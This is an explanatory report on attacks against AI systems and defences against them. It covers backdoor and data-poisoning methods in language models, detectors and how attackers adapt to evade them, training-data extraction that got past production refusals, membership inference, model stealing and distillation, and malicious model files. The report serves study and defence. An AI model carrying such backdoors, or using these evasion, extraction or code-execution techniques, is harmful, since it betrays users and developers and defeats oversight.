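*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (2026) gives a theoretical analysis of a single artificial neuron. If the poisoned share of the training data falls by a factor of 10,000, the trigger has to be 100 times stronger in a model that can't learn new features, but only 10 times stronger in one that can. This may explain why diluting the poisoned data protects so poorly, although a single neuron is far simpler than a language model.

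Overall, the later work supports the main lesson of the 250-document study, that a bigger dataset is not a defence, but it doesn't justify treating 250 documents as a general threshold.

### Other ways in

Developers often collect training images from a published list of web addresses. An attacker can buy expired addresses on the list and put new pictures there. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate that this could poison 0.01 per cent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its 400 million images, for about $60.

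Fine-tuning data is another target, since developers often get it from outside contractors. Souly and colleagues used OpenAI's public service to fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo so that it would switch to German after a trigger. The attack required between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to succeed more than 80 per cent of the time, whether the dataset contained 1,000 examples or 100,000.

Many developers also train on preference data, in which people say which of two answers is better. An attacker among those people can choose the harmful answer whenever the trigger is in the question. Souly and colleagues cite work in which Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor this way.

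An attacker may also change a model's weights directly, without altering the training data. RAND's *Model Manipulation* lists insiders, stolen credentials and tampered build processes among the ways to do this, and says such attacks are easier now that so many people download models from open repositories. A signature on the model file can reveal later tampering, but not what the original developer did.

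Someone who publishes a poisoned model has an easier job than someone who sneaks documents into another developer's data. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the publisher can poison any share of the training set, while most research has tested defences with 5 per cent or less of the data poisoned. Published adapters, small files of extra weights that adjust an existing model, can also carry backdoors. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), the attack became reliable at 23 poisoned examples for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and at 15 or fewer for one with 7 billion.

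### Why a clean test score is not evidence

A test can reveal a backdoor only if it contains the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5 per cent on standard benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3 for the clean model. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, the poisoned agents never issued the malicious command.

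Bayes' rule shows how little a tester learns from such a score:

odds of a backdoor after the test = odds before × P(score | backdoor) ÷ P(score | no backdoor)

If poisoned and clean models are equally likely to get a given test score, that score doesn't change the odds that a model is poisoned. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't help, because random trials can bound the failure rate only for inputs like those tested.

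Tests can still expose a backdoor if the attacker is careless. *SilentCall* found that a model trained on too much poisoned data and too little clean data misbehaves even without the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned about 800 backdoored models and found that some scored unusually on a test of truthfulness or became easy to jailbreak. An unusual result is therefore a reason to investigate, but a model with normal results may still have a backdoor.

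### Checking the data

Developers can record where their training data came from and prefer sources they trust. This depends on those sources staying clean. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5 per cent of the tokens in Wikipedia, enough to poison about 0.27 per cent of a typical pretraining set. Someone who downloads a model also can't use the data records unless its publisher releases them.

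Filtering depends on poisoned examples looking different from clean ones, and on the filter catching nearly all of them. If a filter removed 99 per cent of the 500,000 documents in Hu and colleagues' main experiment, 5,000 would remain, twice as many as in their smallest experiment. The documents also read like ordinary technical writing, so a filter has little to distinguish them by.

In their main experiment, Clarke and colleagues told a language model to answer only in German, then had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. They kept only answers that were lists of numbers, so the data contained no German. A second copy of the model, fine-tuned on 5,000 of these answers, never replied in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 number lists that the same model had produced without the German instruction, the copy answered in German 72 per cent of the time if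 the prompt mentioned Michael, and never for other names. An auditor who tested only the 5,000 poisoned answers would have found them harmless.

This kind of hidden transfer works only if the model that writes the numbers and the model that learns from them are copies of the same original, as they were here. But Clarke and colleagues saw clean data have the same strengthening effect without any such link, including in the digit experiment.

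### Looking for the trigger

Trigger reconstruction means searching for an input that sets off the backdoor. It usually assumes that the defender knows which bad behaviour to look for. Hughes and colleagues gave defenders that knowledge and the model's weights, but no training data or clean model for comparison. Three gradient-based search methods never found the planted trigger. They instead found general jailbreaks of a kind that also works on models without a backdoor.

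A simple look-up did better. Hughes and colleagues tried about 24,000 random tokens plus the real trigger, and the real one stood out wherever the backdoor worked well. However, a defender wouldn't know the trigger in advance, and trying every three-token sequence from a list that long would mean testing about 14 trillion candidates. The search may be somewhat easier in practice, because *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger can also set off a backdoor.

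A scanner developed by Bullwinkel and colleagues looks for triggers in text the model writes freely, rather than guessing them. It relies on the model having memorised some of its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 samples was related to the backdoor, and it would not have activated it. The test covered only the sampling step, but it suggests that the scanner is better suited to fixed phrases than to styles or topics.

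### Looking inside the model

Some methods look for traces of planted flaws in a model's weights. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, says the programme settled on two approaches, weight analysis and trigger reconstruction.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used a fine-tuned model's weights to calculate a statistic that ranks every token in the vocabulary, and a token from the trigger often came first. The method still worked on 10 of 12 models after the attacker had used clean data to retrain the layers it examines. It failed completely when the attacker added a penalty for high values of the statistic to the training objective, and the backdoor still worked as well as before. As with defences against prompt injection, a detector's results are much weaker evidence if the attacker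 hasn't had a chance to adapt to it.

Other methods examine activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes for each input. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), features of the activations separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the experiment relied on prompts known to contain the trigger, which a defender normally does not have. The features that detected the trigger also did not always control the behaviour, so switching them off might not disable the backdoor. A monitor that looks for harmful requests may also fail, because a trigger makes a harmful request look harmless in the activations, according to the neuron-pruning study.

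### Training the backdoor away

A developer can try to weaken the backdoor by continuing to train the model on clean data. This worked in some of Souly and colleagues' experiments. When they fine-tuned a poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo on about 100 German questions with English answers, the success rate of its German-switching backdoor fell below 30 per cent. But those examples directly opposed the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know what the attacker planted can't write them.

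Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived general clean training almost unchanged. With the file-path trigger, the attack on the largest model succeeded 92.0 per cent of the time after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. It is also unclear whether larger models are safer. In the experiment with discussion posts, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of the poison's effect after fine-tuning and the two largest kept less than 15 per cent, but Hu and colleagues' attack grew stronger with model size. One study planted a preference and the other a fixed command, and the largest models in both were small by current standards.

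None of these methods is reliable, so Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's actions before the computer carries them out. A rule against downloading and running unknown scripts would stop their attack even if nobody had found the trigger. But it would not stop a backdoored coding assistant from writing a subtle security hole into a program, because the user asked the assistant to write code.

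## Answers that reveal training data or the model itself

Some attackers try to recover a model's training data, such as a person's record or a page of text, or to copy the model itself. They often need only the answers that any customer receives.

### Testing whether a record was in the data

Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. If a clinic trains a model on the records of patients with HIV, anyone who can show that a neighbour's record was used learns the diagnosis, even if the model never outputs any of the record.

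Membership inference is possible because training lowers a model's error on its training records, so the model tends to fit them slightly better than similar records it has never seen. The simplest attack measures the error on a record and guesses "member" if the error is low. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains that this raises many false alarms, because some records are easy for any model. For example, a language model will predict a standard out-of-office reply well even if that exact reply was not in its training text.

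The Likelihood Ratio Attack, or LiRA, corrects for this. The attacker trains many models of the same kind as the target, some with the record in their data and some without. He measures how well each one fits the record, then draws one bell curve for the scores of the models that had the record and another for those that did not. Finally he takes the target's score, *φ*, and compares the heights of the two curves at that point:

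Λ = *p*(*φ* | record in the data) ÷ *p*(*φ* | record not in the data)

If Λ is above a chosen threshold, he concludes that the record was in the data.

If the scores average 4 with the record and 2 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases, a target score of 4.5 gives Λ = *e*³. That score is therefore about 20 times as likely if the record was in the data. For the out-of-office reply, the averages might be 4.6 and 4.4. The same score of 4.5 then gives Λ = 1, so the attacker learns nothing from it.

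According to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result in statistics, no other test based on the same score catches more members at the same false-alarm rate. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) applies the lemma to LiRA, but notes that the attacker needs many extra models to estimate the two curves accurately. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes a version that needs less computation, in which the attacker trains only models without the record and estimates how often they would score as high as the target.

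### Why average accuracy misleads

An attacker can expose many people in a model's training data even if his overall accuracy is close to chance. If he identifies 1 per cent of members (people in the training data) with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, he will be right 50.25 per cent of the time on a test in which half the people are members. With training data covering a million people, he would expose 10,000 of them.

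Another attacker identifies 60 per cent of members and wrongly names 10 per cent of non-members, so he is right 75 per cent of the time on the same test. If he attacks a million people of whom only 1,000 are members, he names about 600 people correctly and 99,900 wrongly. His list is nearly worthless because fewer than 1 per cent of the people on it are members.

Testers therefore set a low false-positive rate, such as 0.1 per cent, and report the share of members identified at that rate. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) adds that attacks that use the same threshold for every record are mostly good at recognising non-members. They confuse easy records that were not in the training data with hard ones that were.

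### What the attacks achieve on language models

Many papers on language models instead report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Several papers reported values of about 0.8.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) explain in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* why some reports of attackers identifying a model's training data are unreliable. The testers had counted text from before the model's cut-off date as training data and text from after it as unseen. Newer text differs from older text, so an attacker could do well on such a test without querying the model, just by noticing which passages mention recent events. In controlled tests, the same kinds of attack often barely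 beat guessing.

Hayes and colleagues then trained more than 4,000 models, with between 10 million and 1 billion weights each, to run LiRA properly for the first time at this scale. They chose each model's training text at random from one collection, so members and non-members differed only by chance. When they trained models of several sizes in the usual way, with one pass through an amount of text suited to the model's size, the attack's AUC ranged from 0.547 to 0.699. Larger models were not consistently more or less exposed.

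Repeating the training data increased the risk. For a model with 44 million weights, one pass through the full dataset gave an AUC of 0.620, while two passes through half of it gave 0.744. A company that fine-tunes a model on a few thousand patient letters over several passes is closer to the second, riskier case.

These results are somewhat reassuring about ordinary pretraining. An outsider could hardly afford to train 128 copies of a leading model, as Hayes and colleagues did with their small ones, so real attackers will probably do worse. But the AUC, which Hayes and colleagues chose partly because it was easier to plot, is an average, and a low value can hide a few records that an attacker could identify with confidence.

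As a simple first check, a model's owner can divide the model's error on unseen records by its error on training records. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack* found that higher ratios were strongly associated with greater success for LiRA. However, a low ratio doesn't show that any particular record is safe.

### Text that a model can repeat

Models sometimes output records from their training data. Researchers call a piece of training text memorised if the model's weights encode it, and extracted if an attacker gets the model to write it out. The usual test is to give the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and check whether it continues with exactly the other 50.

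Checking only for exact copies misses much of the training text that a model can reproduce. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes a passage that a model had no measurable chance of reproducing exactly, but an 86 per cent chance of reproducing with at most five small edits. A filter that blocks only exact copies would let that passage through. The paper also found that larger models were generally at higher risk, and that the risk varied greatly between books, with much more of *The Great Gatsby* memorised than of *Orlando*.

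Companies add safeguards to the models they deploy, so results from models without safeguards may not apply to them. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four deployed models in August and September 2025. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and kept asking for more. They then measured how much of the book the model reproduced in long, nearly word-for-word passages. For the first Harry Potter book, they recovered 95.8 per cent from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1.

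Gemini and Grok simply complied. The researchers needed 258 attempts to get past Claude's safeguards and 5,179 to get past GPT-4.1's, and GPT-4.1 still refused to continue after the first chapter. They used different settings for each model, so the figures can't be used to rank the four models.

Those are the most striking results; most of the experiments recovered 10 per cent of a book or less. The researchers also mainly picked books that an open model was already known to have memorised. Popular books are quoted and copied all over the internet, so the results are little guide to whether a model would reveal a private email that appeared once in its training data. Newer models have since replaced all four. The study does show that the safeguards on some leading products failed to stop the models from revealing memorised text, even to researchers who saw only the written answers and no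 probabilities.

The finding also matters in copyright cases. Ahmed and colleagues cite a German ruling, under appeal when they wrote, that text memorised in a model's weights can itself be an infringing copy.

A tester should measure extraction and membership inference separately. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between the two, so a record that is hard to extract may still be easy to identify as part of the training set.

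### Differential privacy

The tests so far only show what particular attackers managed. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on what any attacker can learn about a single record. Let *M* be a training procedure that includes some randomness, let *D* and *D′* be two datasets that differ in one record, and let *S* be any set of models that training might produce. The procedure is differentially private if, for every such choice,

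Pr[*M(D)* ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*ᵋ · Pr[*M(D′)* ∈ *S*] + *δ*

Here *ε* measures how much one record can change the probabilities, and is unrelated to the limit on pixel changes that uses the same letter. The other term, *δ*, allows for cases that break the *ε* limit, and developers set it close to zero.

This puts a ceiling on membership inference. Let *S* be all the models that would lead an attacker to answer "member" for one particular record. If the record was not in the data, the probability that training produces a model in *S* is his false-positive rate. If the record was in the data, it is his true-positive rate. So

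true-positive rate ≤ *e*ᵋ × false-positive rate + *δ*

With *ε* = 1, negligible *δ* and a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent, the true-positive rate is at most 2.718 × 0.1, or about 0.27 per cent. An attacker who wrongly names one non-member in a thousand can correctly identify at most about 27 members in 10,000, even with the model's weights, unlimited computing power and every other record in the dataset.

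The protection weakens quickly as *ε* grows. The ceiling is 0.74 per cent at *ε* = 2, but at *ε* = 8 the formula gives 298 per cent, which is no limit. A claim that a model is "differentially private" therefore means little without the value of *ε*.

To train a model this way, developers usually change the ordinary training step. The software calculates the gradient (the slope of the error) separately for each example and scales down any gradient larger than a limit *C*. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise in proportion to *C* before adjusting the weights. Scaling down the gradients limits how much one example can affect the model, and the noise hides much of the effect that remains. The noise also hides some of what the developer wants the model to learn, so developers need very large batches to average out the noise.

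*VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report from Google, shows how much private training lowers a language model's scores. Google trained a model with 1 billion weights privately from the start, using about 518,000 sequences of text per batch. The table compares this model's scores, in per cent, with those of an ordinary Google model of similar size and OpenAI's much older GPT-2.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
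|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (school science) | 51.78 | 71.34 | 51.10 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.09 | 61.04 | 47.91 |
| SIQA (social situations) | 46.16 | 49.28 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.24 | 39.75 | 6.00 |

The developers put the private model about five years behind ordinary ones. Privacy accounts for only part of that gap, because Gemma 3 also benefits from newer training methods. But the large drop in general knowledge makes sense, because a model learns an obscure fact from a handful of documents, and differential privacy limits how much it can learn from each.

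In return, the developers detected no memorisation when they tested about a million training samples, even allowing for small differences in wording, whereas they detected some in every ordinary Gemma model.

The formal guarantee of *ε* ≤ 2 applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens, not to one person. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. Under the standard rule for groups of records, *ε* for all seven copies together could be as high as 14, which is too high to be a meaningful limit. Someone whose name appears on hundreds of web pages gets even less protection.

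Developers can preserve accuracy by using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. This protects the fine-tuning data, but the *VaultGemma* report warns that the model may already have memorised personal details during ordinary pretraining, and private fine-tuning does not erase them.

### Recovering weights from answers

Differential privacy protects the training records but does not prevent model extraction, in which someone recovers a model's weights or copies its behaviour by querying it.

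An attacker can recover the weights of a linear model that returns its exact score. The attacker sends an input of all zeros to learn the constant term, then sets one feature at a time to 1. The change in the score is that feature's weight. For a model with 10,000 features, this takes 10,001 queries.

Nobody can do this to a whole language model, but Carlini and colleagues' *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) showed how to recover its last layer. A language model first turns the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, where *h* is called the hidden width. The last layer multiplies that list, *g*, by a table of weights, *W*, to give every token in the vocabulary a score called a logit:

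*z* = *W* · *g*

The model then converts the logits into probabilities. *W* has one row for each of the *l* tokens and one column for each of the *h* numbers, and *h* is much smaller than *l*.

Every list of logits is therefore a weighted sum of the same *h* columns. With a vocabulary of three tokens and a hidden width of two, each answer would be a point in three-dimensional space, and all the points would lie on one plane. With a vocabulary of 100,000 and a width of 4,000, an attacker who collects 5,000 lists of logits will find that at most 4,000 are independent and that he can calculate the rest from those. Counting the independent lists gives him the hidden width. The space they span also gives him *W*, apart from an unknown change of coordinates.

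Carlini and colleagues began with services that return every logit, which are rare, and then developed attacks on services that return less. Some services listed probabilities for only a few top tokens but let customers raise any token's score, which could bring hidden tokens into the list. OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after the researchers reported the problem. OpenAI, for example, stopped customers' score adjustments from affecting the probabilities it returned.

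The attack is now mainly of historical interest. It recovered one layer out of many, and a provider can block it by returning less detail without making the written answers worse. Copying a model's behaviour is much harder to prevent, because the attacker needs only the written answers.

### Copying a model's behaviour

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong "teacher" model and trains a "student" model to imitate them. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes an attack when someone does it to another company's model without permission.

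In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

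By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February, and attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone. The attackers mostly wanted Claude's reasoning, the steps a model writes out before it answers. Training on these steps helps a student model learn how to reach an answer, which the final answer alone doesn't show. Anthropic's own research also found that distillation could substantially improve a student model with fewer exchanges than these campaigns had collected.

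Anthropic says some laboratories tried to copy Claude by sending it their own customers' conversations and training on the replies. Those conversations contained names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of people, so the laboratories exposed their own users' private data.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the laboratories it accuses. Anthropic says it identified them from internet addresses, account details and other technical records, which it has not published in full. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, Moonshot denied in July that it had made its Kimi K3 model by distillation. Exchange counts also measure only how much an attacker collected, without showing how much the attacker's model improved.

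### Limits on queries and answers

A limit on how many questions each customer can ask would block many paying customers if it were low enough to stop these campaigns. The 16 million exchanges spread over 24,000 accounts average only about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could reach legitimately. At its peak, the Alibaba campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day through more than 3,500 accounts, or up to about 860 per account.

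Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of near-identical prompts aimed at one skill, shared payment methods, and synchronised timing. They also restrict what the model returns. Hiding probabilities makes it harder to recover weights or run LiRA, and hiding the reasoning makes the answers less useful for training a student model.

In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) claimed that new measures had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99 per cent. The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude* lists the measures: controls on moving reasoning between accounts, a classifier that blocks attempts to extract reasoning, account bans, usage caps, and charges for blocked queries. Anthropic reports that the classifier wrongly flags less than 0.1 per cent of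 legitimate use, and says it has turned away significant revenue.

Even if the claim is right, a 90 per cent cut to a campaign of 151 million exchanges would leave about 15 million, nearly as many as the three February campaigns combined. Attackers can also switch to another company's model. IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* relays a report, based on anonymous sources, that Anthropic's restrictions pushed Chinese laboratories towards OpenAI's flagship model. Nobody has published evidence for this, and similar answers from two models would not prove it.

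NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that all these leaks are failures of the surrounding application, which allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail. That explanation fits the attack on the last layer well but fits memorisation less well, since Ahmed and colleagues extracted whole books from ordinary written answers. NVIDIA also lists differential privacy among the measures to apply "at the system level", but the form Google used has to be part of training, so a company that builds an application on somebody else's finished model can't add it.

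### Why encryption does not stop these leaks

Encrypting the connection keeps eavesdroppers from reading the answers a service sends to a customer, but it doesn't help here because the attacker is the customer, and his own computer decrypts the answers. Encrypting the stored weights can stop a thief from copying them, but the service still has to use them to answer questions, so a customer who asks for the next page of a novel gets the same page either way.

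A campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July 2026 shows how a model's answers can reveal a secret even when the secret is encrypted. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI encrypts a model's reasoning and sends the encrypted block to the customer's software, which returns it with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store the reasoning between requests. The customer can't read the block, but the model has to be able to use its contents.

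OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* states that the operators manipulated models into reproducing the protected reasoning and "did not break our encryption". On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI logged 16,000 requests that fitted the pattern from more than 4,000 users, or about four each. It did not say how many succeeded. It linked the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, though CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026) notes that OpenAI offered no hard evidence.

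Independent researchers found related flaws at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the companies acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks. OpenAI fixed a flaw that let someone with another user's encrypted reasoning replay it and recover the contents. It also added checks that run while the model is writing an answer and hold the answer back if it might expose reasoning.

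## Model files that carry malicious code, and signing them

The attacks described so far exploit what a model learns or how it answers. An attacker can also use the file that holds the model, because opening some model files runs code. Suppose an engineer at the benefits agency downloads a free face matcher from Hugging Face, a public repository with more than 2.5 million models and 13 million users, according to *ShadowPickle* (2026). If an attacker put malicious code in the file, opening it can let him take over the engineer's computer before the model compares any faces.

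### Why loading a model can run a program

A running model exists in the computer's memory as connected objects, such as layers, settings and large tables of weights. Saving the model turns those objects into a string of bytes, and loading it rebuilds them. Python's standard tool for this is pickle. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that pickle saves an object by writing a short program that reconstructs it, and that loading the file runs that program.

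For a table of weights, the program goes roughly like this:

1. Find the function that builds tables, by its name.
2. Collect its arguments, such as the table's shape and where its numbers are in the file.
3. Call the function with those arguments.
4. Attach the finished table to the right layer.

The pickle format doesn't limit step 1 to functions that build tables. An attacker can name the function that runs operating-system commands and supply a command as its argument. The rest of his file can then rebuild a working face matcher, so the engineer sees it load normally and get normal test scores. By then the command has run with all the permissions of her account. MITRE lists this weakness, unsafe deserialization, as CWE-502.

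PyTorch's file format contains pickle files, and scikit-learn, another popular library, uses pickle directly. PyTorch now loads only weights by default and permits only functions on a fixed list. This restricted mode stops the simple attack, but it has had flaws. Cherny (2026), in *New Vulnerabilities in NVIDIA NeMo and Meta PyTorch Enable Full System Compromise*, reported a memory error that a malicious file could use to bypass the restrictions.

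### Formats that hold only numbers and metadata

Newer formats, such as Hugging Face's safetensors, leave out the program. A safetensors file stores the weights and a block of text, the metadata, that describes them. The loader looks up each table's shape and position in the metadata and copies the numbers into memory, so a file cannot name a function for the loader to call.

But to get a working model, other software still has to build the layers that use the weights. That software often takes its instructions from the metadata or from a settings file stored next to the weights.

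Unit 42 found that three libraries did this unsafely: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three passed settings to Hydra, a configuration tool maintained by Meta. Hydra's `instantiate` function takes a name and some arguments, and calls whatever has that name in Python with those arguments. The developers expected the name of one of their own classes, such as a type of layer, but Hydra also accepts the name of any function, including Python's `exec`, which runs text as code.

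A .nemo file is an archive containing a settings file and a weights file. NeMo passed the settings to Hydra before building the model, so an attacker only had to edit the settings. Uni2TS and FlexTok were vulnerable even though they used only safetensors files for their weights. Uni2TS read its settings from a separate config.json file, while FlexTok could also read them from the metadata inside the safetensors file.

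The flaw in NeMo dated back to at least 2020. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used the NeMo format in January 2026.

Fixing this kind of flaw means deciding which names are safe to call. Hydra's developers wrote a list of banned functions, but the list matches only exact names, and Python often makes the same function available under several names. In NeMo, NVIDIA instead allowed only names with certain prefixes, but an unsafe name can also have a permitted prefix. For example, `nemo.core.classes.common.os.system` begins like one of NeMo's own classes but leads to the function that runs operating-system commands. NeMo therefore also imports each object and checks where it comes from. The Uni2TS and FlexTok developers also added lists of permitted code.

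NeMo has since had more flaws of the same general kind. Cherny's report describes one that let a malicious model run code when somebody imported the model. In July, Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA NeMo Framework Deserialization of Untrusted Data Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2026) described another in the way NeMo reads checkpoints, the saved states of a model. Other libraries may have similar problems. In October 2025, Unit 42 counted more than a hundred Python libraries used by models on Hugging Face. Almost 50 of them used Hydra in some way, though that alone doesn't make a library vulnerable.

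A loader can also contain an ordinary programming error. Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own computer, reads a format called GGUF. Before version 0.17.1, Ollama did not check whether a GGUF file contained as much data as it listed for a table of weights. If a file held 1 megabyte of weights but listed the size as 10 megabytes, Ollama would read the other 9 from adjacent server memory.

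The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this flaw by uploading the file, using Ollama to create a new model from it, and then sending that model to their own server. The new model's "weights" can include passwords for other services and parts of other users' conversations. Ollama doesn't require a login by default, and the flaw probably affected more than 300,000 servers.

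### A server that loads a stranger's model

An attack through NeMo requires someone at the victim's organisation to open the attacker's file, but a flaw in ChromaDB let an attacker make a server fetch and open a malicious file.

ChromaDB is a database that finds documents by meaning, using an embedding model that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Anyone creating a new collection could name an embedding model on Hugging Face, and the server would download and load it. The request could also set `trust_remote_code` to true, which lets Hugging Face's software run any Python files that come with the model. ChromaDB accepted this setting because it checked only that each setting was a simple value, such as a number or true/false.

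Tonglet (2026), in *ChromaToast Served Pre-Auth*, found that the server did all this before checking whether the sender had logged in. An attacker without an account got an error message, but only after his code had run. The code could read the server's passwords and all the data stored there.

Tonglet, who works for HiddenLayer, a company that sells security for AI systems, proposes checking the login before the model loads and removing the settings that let a client control how it loads. Moving the check alone would stop only people who can't log in. HiddenLayer's *Post-Authentication RCE via update_collection* (2026) describes a related flaw, CVE-2026-45833, in which a logged-in user with permission to update a collection can load a malicious model the same way.

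HiddenLayer first wrote to ChromaDB's developers on 17 February 2026, got no reply after three more attempts, and published the flaw on 18 May. An independent researcher told SecurityWeek about reporting it in November 2025 and also getting no reply. The affected versions in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-311* (2026) include 1.5.9, which came out on 5 May and is the newest version listed in Snyk's *chromadb*.

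Until there is a fix, Tonglet recommends using ChromaDB's other server, which is written in the programming language Rust and does not have the flaw, or letting only trusted machines connect. Of the ChromaDB servers that HiddenLayer found exposed to the internet, 73 per cent ran version 1.0.0 or later, where the flaw exists. The vulnerable share is probably smaller, since some of those will be running the Rust server.

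### How serious the flaws are, and whether anyone has used them

Public records rate the severity of a flaw on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Software | Flaw | Severity | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeMo | CVE-2025-23304 | 7.8 or 9.8 | version 2.3.2 |
| Uni2TS | CVE-2026-22584 | 9.8 | July 2025 |
| FlexTok | no CVE number given by Unit 42 | not given | June 2025 |
| Ollama | CVE-2026-7482 | 9.1 | version 0.17.1 |
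| ChromaDB | CVE-2026-45829 | 10.0 or 9.3 | none listed |

NeMo's lower score appears in *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, and the higher one appears in OSV's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025). The higher score is based on the assumption that an attack can happen over the network without any action by a user. That seems too pessimistic, because somebody has to load the malicious file.

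HiddenLayer, the company that reported the ChromaDB flaw, gave it the 10.0 score. *CVE-2026-45829 Detail* (2026), from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), shows that score but no assessment by NVD itself. OSV's score of 9.3 is based on the same judgements about the flaw, but is lower because the known exploit code is only a demonstration.

These scores mainly measure how much damage an attack could do, and evidence of real attacks is scarce. By December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious files that used the flaws in NeMo, Uni2TS or FlexTok. CISA also recorded no exploitation of the NeMo flaw, according to GCVE (2025), or of the Uni2TS flaw, according to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-22584* (2026). HOL, which tracks flaws in AI tools, does not mark the ChromaDB flaw as known to be exploited. This is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because a successful attack on ChromaDB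 looks like a failed request from the outside.

An owner who relies on these records may also learn of a flaw late. Salesforce fixed a flaw in Uni2TS in July 2025, but the CVE record did not appear until January 2026.

### What scanners catch and miss

A model scanner looks for malicious code in a file without loading the model. With a pickle file, for example, it can read the instructions and flag any that call a dangerous function. Hugging Face uses three model scanners, JFrog, Guardian and PickleScan, along with the general malware scanners ClamAV and VirusTotal.

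*ShadowPickle* tested how well such scanners detect attacks designed to evade them. The researchers built three new attacks that hide malicious instructions in a valid pickle file. One of these, Overwritten, evaded the scanners 63 per cent of the time and was 50 per cent more evasive than existing attacks. If the 50 per cent is a relative increase, existing attacks evaded the scanners about 42 per cent of the time. A hub that runs several scanners could do better than the typical scanner, because only one of them needs to flag a file, but the researchers report that their attacks also evaded Hugging Face's checks.

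The 63 per cent applies to files that experts designed to evade detection. Scanners may miss a smaller share of the malicious files people actually upload, since many of those are probably cruder. A buyer would also want to know how often a scanner flags harmless files. On a hub with 2.5 million models, wrongly flagging one in a thousand would produce 2,500 false alarms.

Scanners that focus on pickle files can miss code elsewhere. Unit 42 reported that Hugging Face did not flag safetensors or NeMo files as potentially unsafe, and did not make their metadata easy to inspect. Palo Alto Networks, which has a commercial interest in the claim, says its product detects this kind of malicious metadata.

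A scanner also has to check the file before the model loads. Scanning everything the agency's engineers download doesn't protect a ChromaDB server that fetches a model directly from Hugging Face during a request. And a scanner that looks for code won't find a backdoor in the weights, which are only numbers.

An organisation that has to open an untrusted pickle file can do so on a machine with no network connection and no stored passwords, then save the weights as safetensors for everyone else to use.

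### Signing a model

A signature lets the agency check that it has the same files the publisher released. A model usually comes as several files, and the attack on Uni2TS showed that changing a small settings file can be enough for an attack. The model-signing specification from OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, therefore uses one signature to cover the weights, settings and any other related files, including datasets.

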